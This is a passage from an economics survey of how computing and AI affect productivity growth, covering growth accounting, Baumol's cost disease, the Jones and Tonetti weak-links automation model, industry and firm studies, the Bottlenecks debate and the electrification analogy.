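The latest American growth accounts, published jointly by the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, break down growth in total output rather than output per hour, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Byrne and his co-authors. From 1997 to 2024, makers of computers and electronics supplied 0.17 of the 0.65 points of yearly TFP growth, more than a quarter, with only about 1.5% of the economy's value added (BEA 2026). Computer systems design, software and other publishing, and data processing supplied another 0.15 points, which brings the combined share of these industries to nearly half.

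The contribution from using IT has moved from machines to programs.

| Points a year | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| Computers and communications equipment in use | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Software in use | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| TFP, all industries | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Hardware and software together added 0.43 percentage points a year to growth in the long period and 0.39 in the recent one. Oliner and Sichel, looking only at business, estimated that they added 1.08 points in 1996–99. The faster growth after 2021 came from labour, as more people worked more hours during the recovery from the pandemic.

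The fall in hardware's contribution is surprising, since companies were already buying many AI processors by 2024. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a similar decline. In its figures, information-processing equipment, a group that also includes medical instruments and photocopiers, contributed 0.5 points to growth in business capital in 2019 and 0.3 in 2024. Three years is a short period, and neither set of detailed figures covers the much larger spending on AI data centres in 2025 and 2026.

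Software's contribution is harder to measure than hardware's. When a company writes its own programs, statisticians have often estimated the price from programmers' wages. Jorgenson pointed out that this assumes programmers never become more productive. If they do, the accounts understate what software adds.

### What the accounts assume

Growth accounting infers what a computer adds to output from what it costs. If a company bought a thousand computers in 1997 and left half of them unused, the accounts would still credit all of them with earning 68% of their price that year. If the computers were worth far more to the company than they cost, the accounts would record the extra output as TFP rather than attribute it to computers.

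Different assumptions about costs can determine whether computers appear to have raised or lowered growth. Oliner and Sichel compared four estimates of what using computer hardware added to yearly output growth, three of them for the late 1990s. Their own was about 0.6 percentage points. Karl Whelan, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, got 0.82 by assuming that old computers stay fully useful until their owners scrap them. Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Michael Kiley, another colleague, got minus 0.27 for 1985–98. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and he estimated that the disruption from rapid investment outweighed everything computers produced. He expected a gain of about half a point a year once the investment boom ended.

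Oliner and Sichel replied that Kiley's method exaggerates the temporary part of the cost of computers, because much of that cost, such as support and training, continues long after installation. The later accounts allow for moderate disruption and still find a large contribution from IT. Kiley's negative figure is therefore probably too pessimistic, but the other three estimates vary enough that even a careful one is uncertain.

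The accounts also can't identify spillovers, which are benefits that a computer's owner doesn't capture. If a supermarket shares its sales records with a dairy, the dairy may waste less milk. The dairy's TFP then rises without new equipment, and the gain appears under "the rest of business". The 0.90 points in that row for 1995–2004 could include many such gains or almost none. Highfill and Samuels say economists who studied the period found limited evidence of spillovers from IT.

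This uncertainty also affects forecasts. Byrne and his co-authors projected that output per hour would grow 1.8% a year in the long run, or about 2.5% if IT improved faster. Faster TFP growth in IT production directly accounted for only 0.08 percentage points of the difference. Much of the rest came from an assumption that better IT would raise TFP growth in other industries from 0.34% to 0.62% a year, and from the extra investment that faster TFP growth would encourage.

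The division between TFP and capital deepening can also mislead. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, argued that the usual method misstates the importance of productivity because some inputs, including capital, are themselves produced. The 0.78 points from using IT therefore resulted partly from progress in producing IT, at home or abroad.

Growth accounting records which inputs and industries grew, so it also cannot show what would have happened without computers. Businesses would have spent some of the money on other equipment, and many of the engineers who designed chips would have worked on engines, drugs or machine tools, so some of the lost growth would have reappeared in other industries. But some companies could not have existed without cheap chips, and their absence would have reduced growth by more than the chip industry's small weight suggests.

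## Growth theory: when fast progress in one sector raises the total

Hulten's theorem weights an industry's progress by the industry's size, which changes over time. When a product keeps getting cheaper, buyers may spend a growing or shrinking share of their money on it. Over a few decades, that change can matter more than the industry's initial size.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, showed how a large, fast-improving sector can end up adding almost nothing to growth. He sorted activities by the role labour plays in them. The buyer of an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work it took to make, so the maker can keep cutting them. In teaching or live music, the work is largely the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work in total, and audiences would not want it played faster. Horn players' wages still have to rise roughly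 in line with factory wages, or people would stop becoming horn players, so concerts cost more every year. The Baumol effect is this tendency of slow-improving sectors to become more expensive and take a growing share of spending or work.

### Baumol's two sectors

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and no other inputs. Fifty make computers and fifty cut hair. Productivity grows 10% a year in computer making and not at all in hairdressing, and people use the two products in a fixed proportion whatever they cost. Each year the computer makers could outproduce the hairdressers, so some of them change jobs until the two outputs are back in proportion. Baumol's formula for total growth is

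growth = r ÷ (1 + K × e^(r × t))

where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is the number of years, and K is the number of workers in the slow sector for each one in the fast sector at the start (here, 1). This equals 10% multiplied by the share of workers still making computers.

Overall growth starts at 5% a year. After 20 years, productivity in the computer factories is still growing 10% a year, but only 12 workers make computers, and overall growth has fallen to about 1.2%. Output has risen by 76%, but it can never quite double, because 100 hairdressers can cut only twice as much hair as 50.

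Nobody in this economy gets poorer, because an hour's wage buys as many haircuts as ever and far more computers. Haircuts become 10% more expensive each year relative to computers entirely because of progress in computers.

Growth stays higher if people shift their purchases toward the product that gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one product replaces another. At an elasticity of one, a 1% fall in the relative price of computers raises the relative quantity sold by 1%, so people keep spending half their money on each product and fifty workers stay in each industry. The table shows total growth, in per cent a year, for this and other elasticities.

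| Elasticity | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 times the start |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 4 times the start |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | none |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between computers and other goods is above one, buyers switch to computers so readily that computer making comes to dominate the economy. If it is below one, growth fades, though this can take a long time. At an elasticity of 0.5, output more than doubles in the first 20 years. So even where Baumol's argument applies, fast progress in one sector can raise living standards a good deal before it stops helping.

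In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) tested these predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. The relative prices of slow-improving industries rose and their real output fell behind, yet their share of the economy grew. This suggests an elasticity between zero and one, since their real output would have kept up at an elasticity of zero and their share would have stayed the same at one. The inference is rough, because people also want more health care and schooling as they get richer, whatever the price. Nordhaus also found that the shift towards slow-improving industries lowered overall productivity growth, as Baumol had predicted.

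Baumol was less successful at naming the slow industries. He thought the nature of the work determined which industries were slow, and he included retailing among them, expecting only occasional gains from self-service and supermarkets. But retailers and wholesalers supplied a third of American TFP growth between 1987 and 2016, probably with some help from scanners and stock-tracking software. If computers can make a slow industry improve steadily, even at a modest rate, they can raise long-run growth. In the example with fixed proportions, if hairdressers became 1% more productive each year, total growth would never fall below 1%.

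### Slow industries that sell to other producers

*Must the growth rate decline?* (Oulton 1999), a Bank of England working paper, showed that overall growth can speed up when workers move into an industry whose productivity grows slowly, if that industry sells to other producers and not, like Baumol's hairdressers, to households.

His example compares two economies, each with a car industry and one other industry. The other industry is hairdressing in one economy and business services, such as accounting, which only the car makers buy, in the second. Suppose that in both economies car TFP grows 2% a year, productivity in the other industry grows 1%, and the other industry's share of workers rises from 10% to 30%.

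In the economy with haircuts, total growth is an average of the two industries' rates, and it falls from 1.9% to 1.7%. In the economy with business services, households buy only cars, so total growth is the growth of car output. A 2% rise in the car industry's TFP saves 2% of everything that goes into a car, including the accountants' time, so it adds the full 2% to total growth however workers are divided between the two industries. The accountants' own productivity growth adds to this in proportion to their number, so total growth rises from 2.1% to 2.3% as their number grows.

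The result requires productivity in the service industry to be rising, however slowly. Car makers must also be able to replace their own staff with bought services fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), or competition would move workers out of business services. Oulton warns against treating the result as policy advice, because a government that pushed more people into accounting than car makers wanted to pay for would lower output.

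Some of the evidence fits. In Britain, the sales of finance and business services rose from 8% of the economy's final output in 1979 to 20% in 1995, and nearly all of the increase went to other producers. The industry's TFP grew only about 0.7% a year, yet Oulton calculates that its expansion added 0.08 percentage points to Britain's annual TFP growth of 0.94%. The effect is small, but by Baumol's argument the expansion should have slowed growth. In the United States, the weight of business services rose by half between 1977 and 1992, and about three quarters of their sales went to other producers. Finance and insurance grew about as fast but sold mostly to final buyers. But American figures at the time showed TFP falling in finance, insurance and property. If that was right, their expansion slowed growth, though Oulton suspected that statisticians had underestimated their output.

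One objection is that much of the growth in business services came from relabelling. When a factory replaces its own cleaners with a cleaning firm, the same work moves from manufacturing to services in the statistics. Oulton replies that companies would not keep outsourcing for decades unless outside firms did the work more cheaply, though he accepts that they may sometimes be cheaper because they pay lower wages.

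Oulton's reasoning applies to fast industries as well as slow ones. Almost all chips are sold to other producers, so the chip industry's weight in the economy could grow without any other industry's weight shrinking. But in the United States its weight fell after 2003, partly because production moved abroad. The weight also depends on whether businesses such as factories and banks can substitute cheap computing for other inputs.

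### Production as a chain of tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply Baumol's logic inside the firm. They treat production as a long list of necessary tasks, each done by machines or people, whichever costs less. A firm can't easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, so the tasks that improve least, which economists call weak links, hold back production as a whole.

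In symbols, output Y depends on the amount done of each task, Yᵢ, through

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

where aᵢ measures a task's importance and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because both exponents then equal −1:

1 ÷ Y = sum over all tasks of aᵢ ÷ Yᵢ

Suppose some of the tasks become infinitely productive. Their terms shrink to zero and the others stay as they were. In competitive markets each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of income. If the improved tasks earned a share s, the sum falls to 1 − s of its old size, and output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its old level. The same steps for any σ below one give

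new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is the same arithmetic that limits the gain from adding cores to a chip.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they put at about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would raise GDP by 2%. They also suppose that AI does all the work a person could do remotely with a computer, and does it with infinite productivity. They take this to be half of all labour, which earns about two thirds of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, GDP would rise by 19% (they print 18%). The table gives new output as a multiple of old output.

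| Share of income made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (work done at a computer) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The gains from software are small at any of these values, while those from automating most work depend enormously on σ.

The 2% share is probably too low, because it leaves out programs that banks and retailers write for themselves. It is roughly the size of the publishing industry, which sells packaged software. Doubling the share would roughly double the gain, but the gain would still be small.

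More seriously, the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that people whose work AI has taken over do nothing afterwards. In Baumol's example, the computer makers who were no longer needed became hairdressers. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with no extra equipment, the same production function would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3. Retraining programmers as nurses and electricians would take years, so the 19% figure suits the short run better. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth do let people change tasks.

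### Evidence on the elasticity

To make the case for weak links, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The comparison illustrates the idea but gives little evidence about the value of σ. Suppose σ were one, so that no task was a weak link in this sense, and computers earned a steady 4% of income. A 100-million-fold improvement in computers would then multiply output by 100 million to the power 0.04, or about 2.1. A small income share is therefore enough to explain why people did not become millions of times richer.

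Jones and Tonetti provide better evidence by tracking computers' share of private business income. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power in use grew enormously. If cheap computing easily replaced other things, businesses would have bought so much more of it that the share held steady or grew. Offshoring cannot explain the fall, as it might for the chip industry's shrinking weight, because this series counts computers where companies use them rather than where they are made.

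Some of the fall may come from measurement, because statisticians infer what computers earn partly from how fast their prices fall. Given Oliner and Sichel's figures for net return and depreciation, a recorded price fall of 10% a year implies that each dollar's worth of computers earns 44 cents. If prices actually fell 20%, each dollar's worth earned 54 cents, and a recorded share of 3.0% should have been about 3.7%. Price indexes that miss quality improvements would exaggerate the decline. The series also seems to cover only equipment, while companies have been shifting their spending from hardware to software.

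World chip sales, however, almost quadrupled in dollars between 2000 and 2025, while world output grew about three-and-a-half-fold, so chips have roughly kept their share of spending. Both years were booms for the industry. The elasticity for computing as a whole could therefore be closer to one than to 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti also rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. In a 2022 survey of that research, Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite two other studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because a firm can replace labour with capital by automating another task, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

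The elasticity may be higher over long periods. A company short of typists this year has few options, but over thirty years it can redesign the office to need none. Jones and Tonetti deal with this partly by defining tasks broadly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model the task stays the same while the method changes, so much of what looks like easy substitution over a century counts as progress within a task. This broad definition makes a low σ easier to defend but σ itself harder to measure directly.

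The formula also has trouble with new products, because it takes today's shares of income as given and computing can create things that nobody was buying before. Baumol noted in 1967 that broadcasting and records had produced close substitutes for live performance, and that their productivity had grown spectacularly. The five horn players still need two and a half hours of labor, but a recording can reach millions of people. Applying the weak-links formula to concerts in 1900 would have missed most of the gain in how much music people hear. Jones and Tonetti tried adding new products to their model as a separate source of growth. They report that this gave many of the same predictions but made the model much more complicated, so they left it for later work.

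### How much automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti's model also gives an account of past growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so on the day of the switch it saves nothing. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They write this as

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' yearly improvement − people's yearly improvement)

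The baseline combines people's own improvement at their tasks with other sources of productivity, such as better products. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, one estimate puts the baseline at −0.1% a year at most and finds that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Capital earned 35% of income, and 35% of 3.6 is about 1.3 points, which accounts for all of the 1.2% yearly growth in TFP.

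They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. 87% of TFP growth disappears. The tasks that machines were already doing become so cheap that capital's share of income drops almost to zero, and further progress in them hardly matters. Ruling out new tasks after 1987 instead removes half of TFP growth in retailing and 57% in car making, but only 20% in the computer industry, where most of the growth came from the baseline.

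If this is right, better chips do little for the economy unless they also take on new tasks. That would help explain why output per hour grew slowly after 2004 even though processor performance grew 25% a year. But it leaves much of the timing unexplained, because Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate at which machines took over tasks across private business slowed only slightly after 2000.

Those estimates are also the weakest part of the work. No official series records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of each was automated at ten-year intervals. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The instructions for the car industry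 covered only tasks that already existed 75 years ago, so work that has appeared since counts only as a new way of doing an old task.

Jones and Tonetti call their own measurement "heroic". They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. They have also tested the case where the true rate of automation was half as high. The minimum gap between machines and people then falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and they don't report how much growth would have been lost if automation had been frozen. Changing σ weakens the result less. Freezing automation would have removed 57% of total growth at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning that TFP would have fallen in the second case.

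Jones and Tonetti's estimates also assume that inventors would have improved machines just as fast without new tasks for them to do, though the two economists accept that research would probably have gone elsewhere. The estimates have also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth. By the end of March, the figure for private business was 87%. The claim that new uses mattered a great deal is much safer than either percentage.

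### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation affect research as well as production. More automation raises output, some of which pays for research that improves the machines, so they can take on more tasks. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks that still need people slow it down. They run the model twice, with different assumptions about how fast machines improve relative to people.

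| | Machines gain on people as in all private business | Machines gain as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machines and people (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth in income per person at the start (% a year) | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | unbounded around 2060 |

The equations give an "unbounded" result when machines can do every task and also improve themselves through research. Nobody can have an infinite income, so the model stops being useful at that point. If even 3% of tasks always need people, the Baumol effect eventually pulls growth in both versions down towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, though, the need for people in those tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

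The faster simulation starts in 2020, but American income per person has grown by well under 4.2% a year since 2019, so the simulated growth did not begin on that date. The result is better read as meaning that the process takes about forty years from whenever machines everywhere start to improve like computers. The simulation also uses only the speed at which machines gained on people in the computer industry, and leaves out the industry's large baseline growth, which includes much of what made computing exceptional.

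The slower simulation is less solid than its smooth curve suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in a single number, which is approximately

strength = (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth in total output

Growth eventually settles down if the strength is below one and accelerates without limit if it is above one. The estimate for private business is 0.95, which leads to growth of 19% a year in the very distant future. If the language model's automation rate is twice the true one, the formula gives a strength of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3%. If the rate is right but σ is 0.5, the strength is 1.3 and growth accelerates without limit. Because the growth model can support almost any view of the distant future, its forecasts for the next few decades deserve more attention.

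Those forecasts are modest in the slower case. Timothy Taylor's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's essay. In slides for a May 2026 talk on the essay, Jones used updated simulations in which growth is somewhat faster, reaching 13% a year by 2040 in the case he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". He also points out that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines and computers. He suggests that each great invention may only have kept growth from falling. On that view, computing did lift the whole economy, by replacing growth that older technologies no longer supplied.

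### Whether AI will spread faster

Critics who expect more from AI mostly accept the weak-links argument but dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains little specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In a real economy, inventors should concentrate on the task that holds back the rest, because it is the most profitable one to fix.

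Coey also suggests counting AI agents as a third kind of worker, alongside people and ordinary machines. Companies could then increase the supply of labour by buying more agents, which would relieve the shortage that slows growth in the model. AI might also make research more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, whereas Jones and Tonetti take the productivity of research from past data. People and machines also often do a task together. A nurse with good software may look after more patients, but in the model computers don't make people better at the tasks they still do. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

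The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can carry what they learn from one task to another. He argues that once machines can do all the work that growth requires, the elasticity between human tasks stops mattering, and shortages of things such as energy limit growth instead.

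The two sides disagree about when AI will be able to do particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably spend several more decades doing tasks such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. In reply, Jones points to self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by the American military's research agency in 2005 and are still spreading more than twenty years later. He also notes that, because reading scans is only part of their job, radiologists have become more numerous and better paid since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

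These examples are good reasons to doubt forecasts that go straight from a demonstration to a transformed industry. They are weaker evidence about AI now, because each of the earlier systems could do only one thing. Teaching a car to drive, for example, brought engineers almost no closer to automating the reading of medical scans. If one system can learn many tasks, past rates of automation may be a poor guide to future ones. Even the faster simulation, which was designed to represent a break with the past, assumes a pace that one industry has already achieved.

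Tracking computers' share of income is one way to tell before 2040 who is right. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share falls when computers get cheaper at the tasks they already do and rises when they take on new tasks quickly enough. It rose in the late 1990s. If AI is spreading to new tasks much faster than earlier software did, the share should rise again and stay up after the first rush of investment ends.

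## Statistical studies of the industries and firms that use computers

Growth accounting and the weak-links models both rest on assumptions about what computers add to output. Statistical studies can test these assumptions more directly by comparing industries or firms that bought many computers with those that bought few. If computers help their users a lot, the heavy users should have outperformed the others.

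### Factories that bought more computers

In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) compared 387 American manufacturing industries between 1980 and 2009, measuring IT use by the share of each industry's investment that went on computers. Output per worker grew much faster in the industries that used IT heavily. An industry one standard deviation above the average on this measure gained about 10% on the average industry every decade.

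Nearly all of this lead came from the industries that make computers. Among the other 359 industries, the lead of heavy computer users peaked at only a few per cent in the late 1990s, shrank after 2001 and had disappeared by 2009.

Spending on computers could be a poor measure of how much computing a factory uses, because much of it is inside robots and machine tools. The economists also used Census Bureau surveys from 1988 and 1993 that asked factories in five high-tech sectors which of 17 advanced technologies they had. Industries with more of these technologies raised their output per worker faster in the 1980s and 1990s, but they gained almost nothing further after 1999.

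Even the gains of the 1990s look odd. In the industries that used computers heavily, output and employment both fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose because employment fell faster. If computers had cut their costs, these industries should have been able to lower their prices and sell more. Their sales in dollars also fell, so price indexes that missed improvements in quality don't seem to explain the fall in recorded output. The employment losses stopped around 2000, which is hard to explain if steadily improving computers were replacing workers.

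Acemoglu and colleagues also found that an industry's computer spending in 1977 and 1982 predicted its productivity growth in the 1990s better than its spending in later years did. They report this to show that their measure was not out of date, but one would also expect it if computers did raise productivity and factories took ten years or more to learn to use them.

The comparison cannot detect a gain that heavy and light users shared equally. It also covers only manufacturing.

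### Shops, warehouses and brokers

Studies of the whole economy found larger gains. In 2002 Kevin Stiroh, then at the New York Fed, compared 61 American industries before and after 1995. Annual productivity growth rose about two percentage points more in industries where IT made up an above-average share of equipment than in the rest. His data ended in 2000, before the gains faded. That may explain part of the apparent conflict with the manufacturing study, although the effect he found was also much bigger.

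Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, looked at services separately and found that growth in output per worker rose from about 0.7% a year in 1987–95 to 2.6% in 1995–2001. They announced that Baumol's disease had been cured. Retailing, wholesaling and finance accounted for much of the improvement.

Retailing shows why the effect of computers is hard to isolate. In 2001 the consultancy McKinsey traced nearly all the national speed-up after 1995 to six of 59 sectors: retailing, wholesaling, securities dealing, telecommunications, chips and computers. In retailing, it credited much of the improvement to Walmart, which combined bar codes and electronic ordering with very large stores and central warehouses, and to rivals that copied it. Hotels and high-street banks also spent heavily on computers, but McKinsey found little benefit.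 Brokers handled far more trades per employee once customers could trade online, but a stock-market boom was also increasing the number of trades.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan later followed individual American shops through the 1990s. Almost all the growth in retail productivity came from new shops, mostly branches of chains, that replaced less productive ones. Existing shops hardly improved. A computer system that makes a chain more efficient therefore raises national productivity only as fast as the chain can find sites, build shops and drive competitors out of business.

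### When some inputs improve and others don't

*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) offers a different reason why progress in computing might not benefit the industries that use computers, which is that an industry often needs several of its inputs to improve before it can make a better product. A car maker can do little with better engine software and sensors if batteries, drivetrains and tyres stay as they were. This resembles the argument about weak links among tasks, except that an input that improves slowly holds back invention as well as current output.

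Batteries are the main example. Lead-acid batteries stored little energy for their weight and charged slowly. Nickel-metal hydride cells were good enough for the Toyota Prius of 1997, but its petrol engine still supplied most of the power. Lithium-ion cells then made fully electric cars practical, along with camera drones and other products that few people had foreseen. The old batteries had become a bottleneck only because electronics had improved so much more.

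The economists turned the idea into an equation:

industry's TFP growth = a × average TFP growth of its suppliers + b × variance of its suppliers' TFP growth + other terms

The variance is the average squared distance of the suppliers' growth rates from their mean. Both the mean and the variance give more weight to suppliers that the industry buys more from. If uneven progress among suppliers does harm, b should be negative.

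Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the equation on 462 manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. They then estimated it again from 1987, adding 42 industries outside manufacturing. In their basic estimate for manufacturing, a is 0.81 and b is −0.74.

| Suppliers' TFP growth over five years | Average | Variance | Loss in the industry's own TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 0 | none |
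| 20% and 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.7 points |
| 30% and −10% | 10% | 0.04 | 3.0 points |

In the real data, TFP growth is about 0.9 percentage points slower when the variance is twice as high. That is a large effect, since the average manufacturing industry's TFP grew by 1.8% over five years.

The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled from its level before the mid-1970s, largely because TFP grew much faster in computers and chips. The economists calculate that manufacturing TFP would have grown by 6.5% instead of 3.3% in 1997–2007 if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level. These figures appear to be averages for five-year periods, which would make them roughly 1.3% and 0.65% a year.

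Acemoglu and his co-authors also imagine trimming the growth of the ten fastest industries and speeding up the slower half by just enough to keep the average the same. Manufacturing TFP growth would then have been 0.6 points higher. Drugs and basic chemicals are among the slow-growing industries that matter most in this calculation, and makers of surgical instruments and industrial valves are among the customers that slow suppliers hold back. But nobody knows whether growth can be moved around like this. If drugs are harder to improve than chips, sending chip researchers to work on drugs would lower the average. They accept this and draw no firm policy conclusions.

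### How far to trust the estimate

An oil shock or a recession could hit an industry and its suppliers at the same time and create a false link between them. To guard against this, the economists predicted the growth of American suppliers from the growth of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain. The estimate of b for all industries barely changed (−0.90 against −0.88) but became much less precise. Uneven growth among suppliers in the next five years also did not predict slower growth now, which it might have done if both reflected a long-running trend. A version with data from nine countries gave an estimate of −0.82.

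They then repeated the exercise with patents, linking fields of technology by their citations to each other. Fields that drew on unevenly advancing fields increased their own patenting more slowly. This result is useful support because it doesn't rely on price indexes, but it depends heavily on computing. When the economists removed the group of patents that includes computers, b shrank from −0.96 to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main result for productivity still holds when the computer industry is removed, but its margin of error becomes almost five times as wide.

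Taken literally, the estimates also imply that other factories would have been more productive if computers had improved more slowly. In the theory, progress by any supplier helps its customers, but in the fitted equation the penalty for variance grows with the square of a supplier's lead. With a at 0.81 and b at −0.74, further progress harms customers once a supplier's five-year growth is about 54 points above the average. TFP in American computer making grew about 16% a year around 2000, enough to double in five years. It is hard to see how a cheaper computer could make its buyer less inventive. More likely, the equation is unreliable at such extremes, which also strongly influence the estimate.

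The volume that carried the paper also printed two comments, by La'O and Piga (2023) and by Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*. In the most serious criticism, Fernald and Piga point out that the productivity data behind the main estimates look very different from other sources. The data show neither the slowdown of the early 1970s, nor the speed-up of the mid-1990s, nor the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

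This undermines the headline calculation, which uses growing imbalance to explain why manufacturing did badly in 1997–2007. In the official accounts, manufacturing did not do badly in those years, and 2000 to 2007 was the best period in three decades for factories outside computing. The slowdown that the calculation is meant to explain may therefore not have happened.

Fernald and Piga also repeated the analysis with better data for broader groups of industries. The result reversed, and uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. Broad groups could hide real bottlenecks, because they average a slow chemical maker with faster ones. And when they corrected some odd income shares in the original data, the harmful effect got stronger. Even so, an effect that changes sign with the data set is a poor basis for a growth forecast. Fernald and Piga call the idea "an intriguing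 conjecture", which seems about right. The battery story is persuasive as history, but the claim that imbalance explains most of the American slowdown is not well supported.

### Dynamos and factory floors

An older explanation for disappointing results from computers is that firms need time to reorganise around them. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that is used in most industries, keeps improving and leads its users to invent further things. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Much of the growth from such a technology comes later because it depends on its users' inventions.

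*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, had made the case for computers by comparing them with electric power. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach about half until around 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and owners built several storeys high to keep the shafts short. The whole system turned even if only one machine was working. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, as in Mary Daly's example.

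Later, engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up cheap single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. A breakdown in one department no longer stopped the others. But these changes usually required a new building, and many owners waited because it made little sense to abandon a sound old factory. TFP growth in American manufacturing jumped to about 5% a year in the 1920s. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for roughly half of the jump.

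David's essay appeared when computers still seemed to be doing little for productivity, and productivity growth sped up about five years later. Few explanations in this field have had such a good early test. David and Wright (July 1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compared American electrification with Britain's and saw signs of another phase of faster TFP growth ahead, a forecast that looked good until about 2004.

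The analogy is weaker on speed, because computers added to growth sooner than steam did. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied growth accounting to steam in Britain and found that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year in the 1850s and 1860s, some eighty years or more after James Watt improved the engine. Byrne and his co-authors estimate that making and using IT already added 0.77 points a year to American growth in 1974–95, when people were complaining that computers did nothing.

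### Firms that reorganised

If reorganisation causes the delay, it should be visible inside firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, companies that added computers gained about as much output as the computers cost, as growth accounting assumes. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large.

Errors in the records of how many computers a company owned could explain some of this difference, because they obscure the link between computers and output more over one year than over seven. But they would not explain why the long-run gain was so much larger than the cost. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think that the companies were also retraining staff and changing how they worked, and that the estimated gain from computers includes the results of both.

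They describe one manufacturer of medical products that bought flexible, computer-controlled machines and at first gained very little. The old machines were slow to switch between products, so the workers had learned to avoid switching, and they ran the new machines the same way. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a young, specially chosen workforce. Production improved so much that the managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

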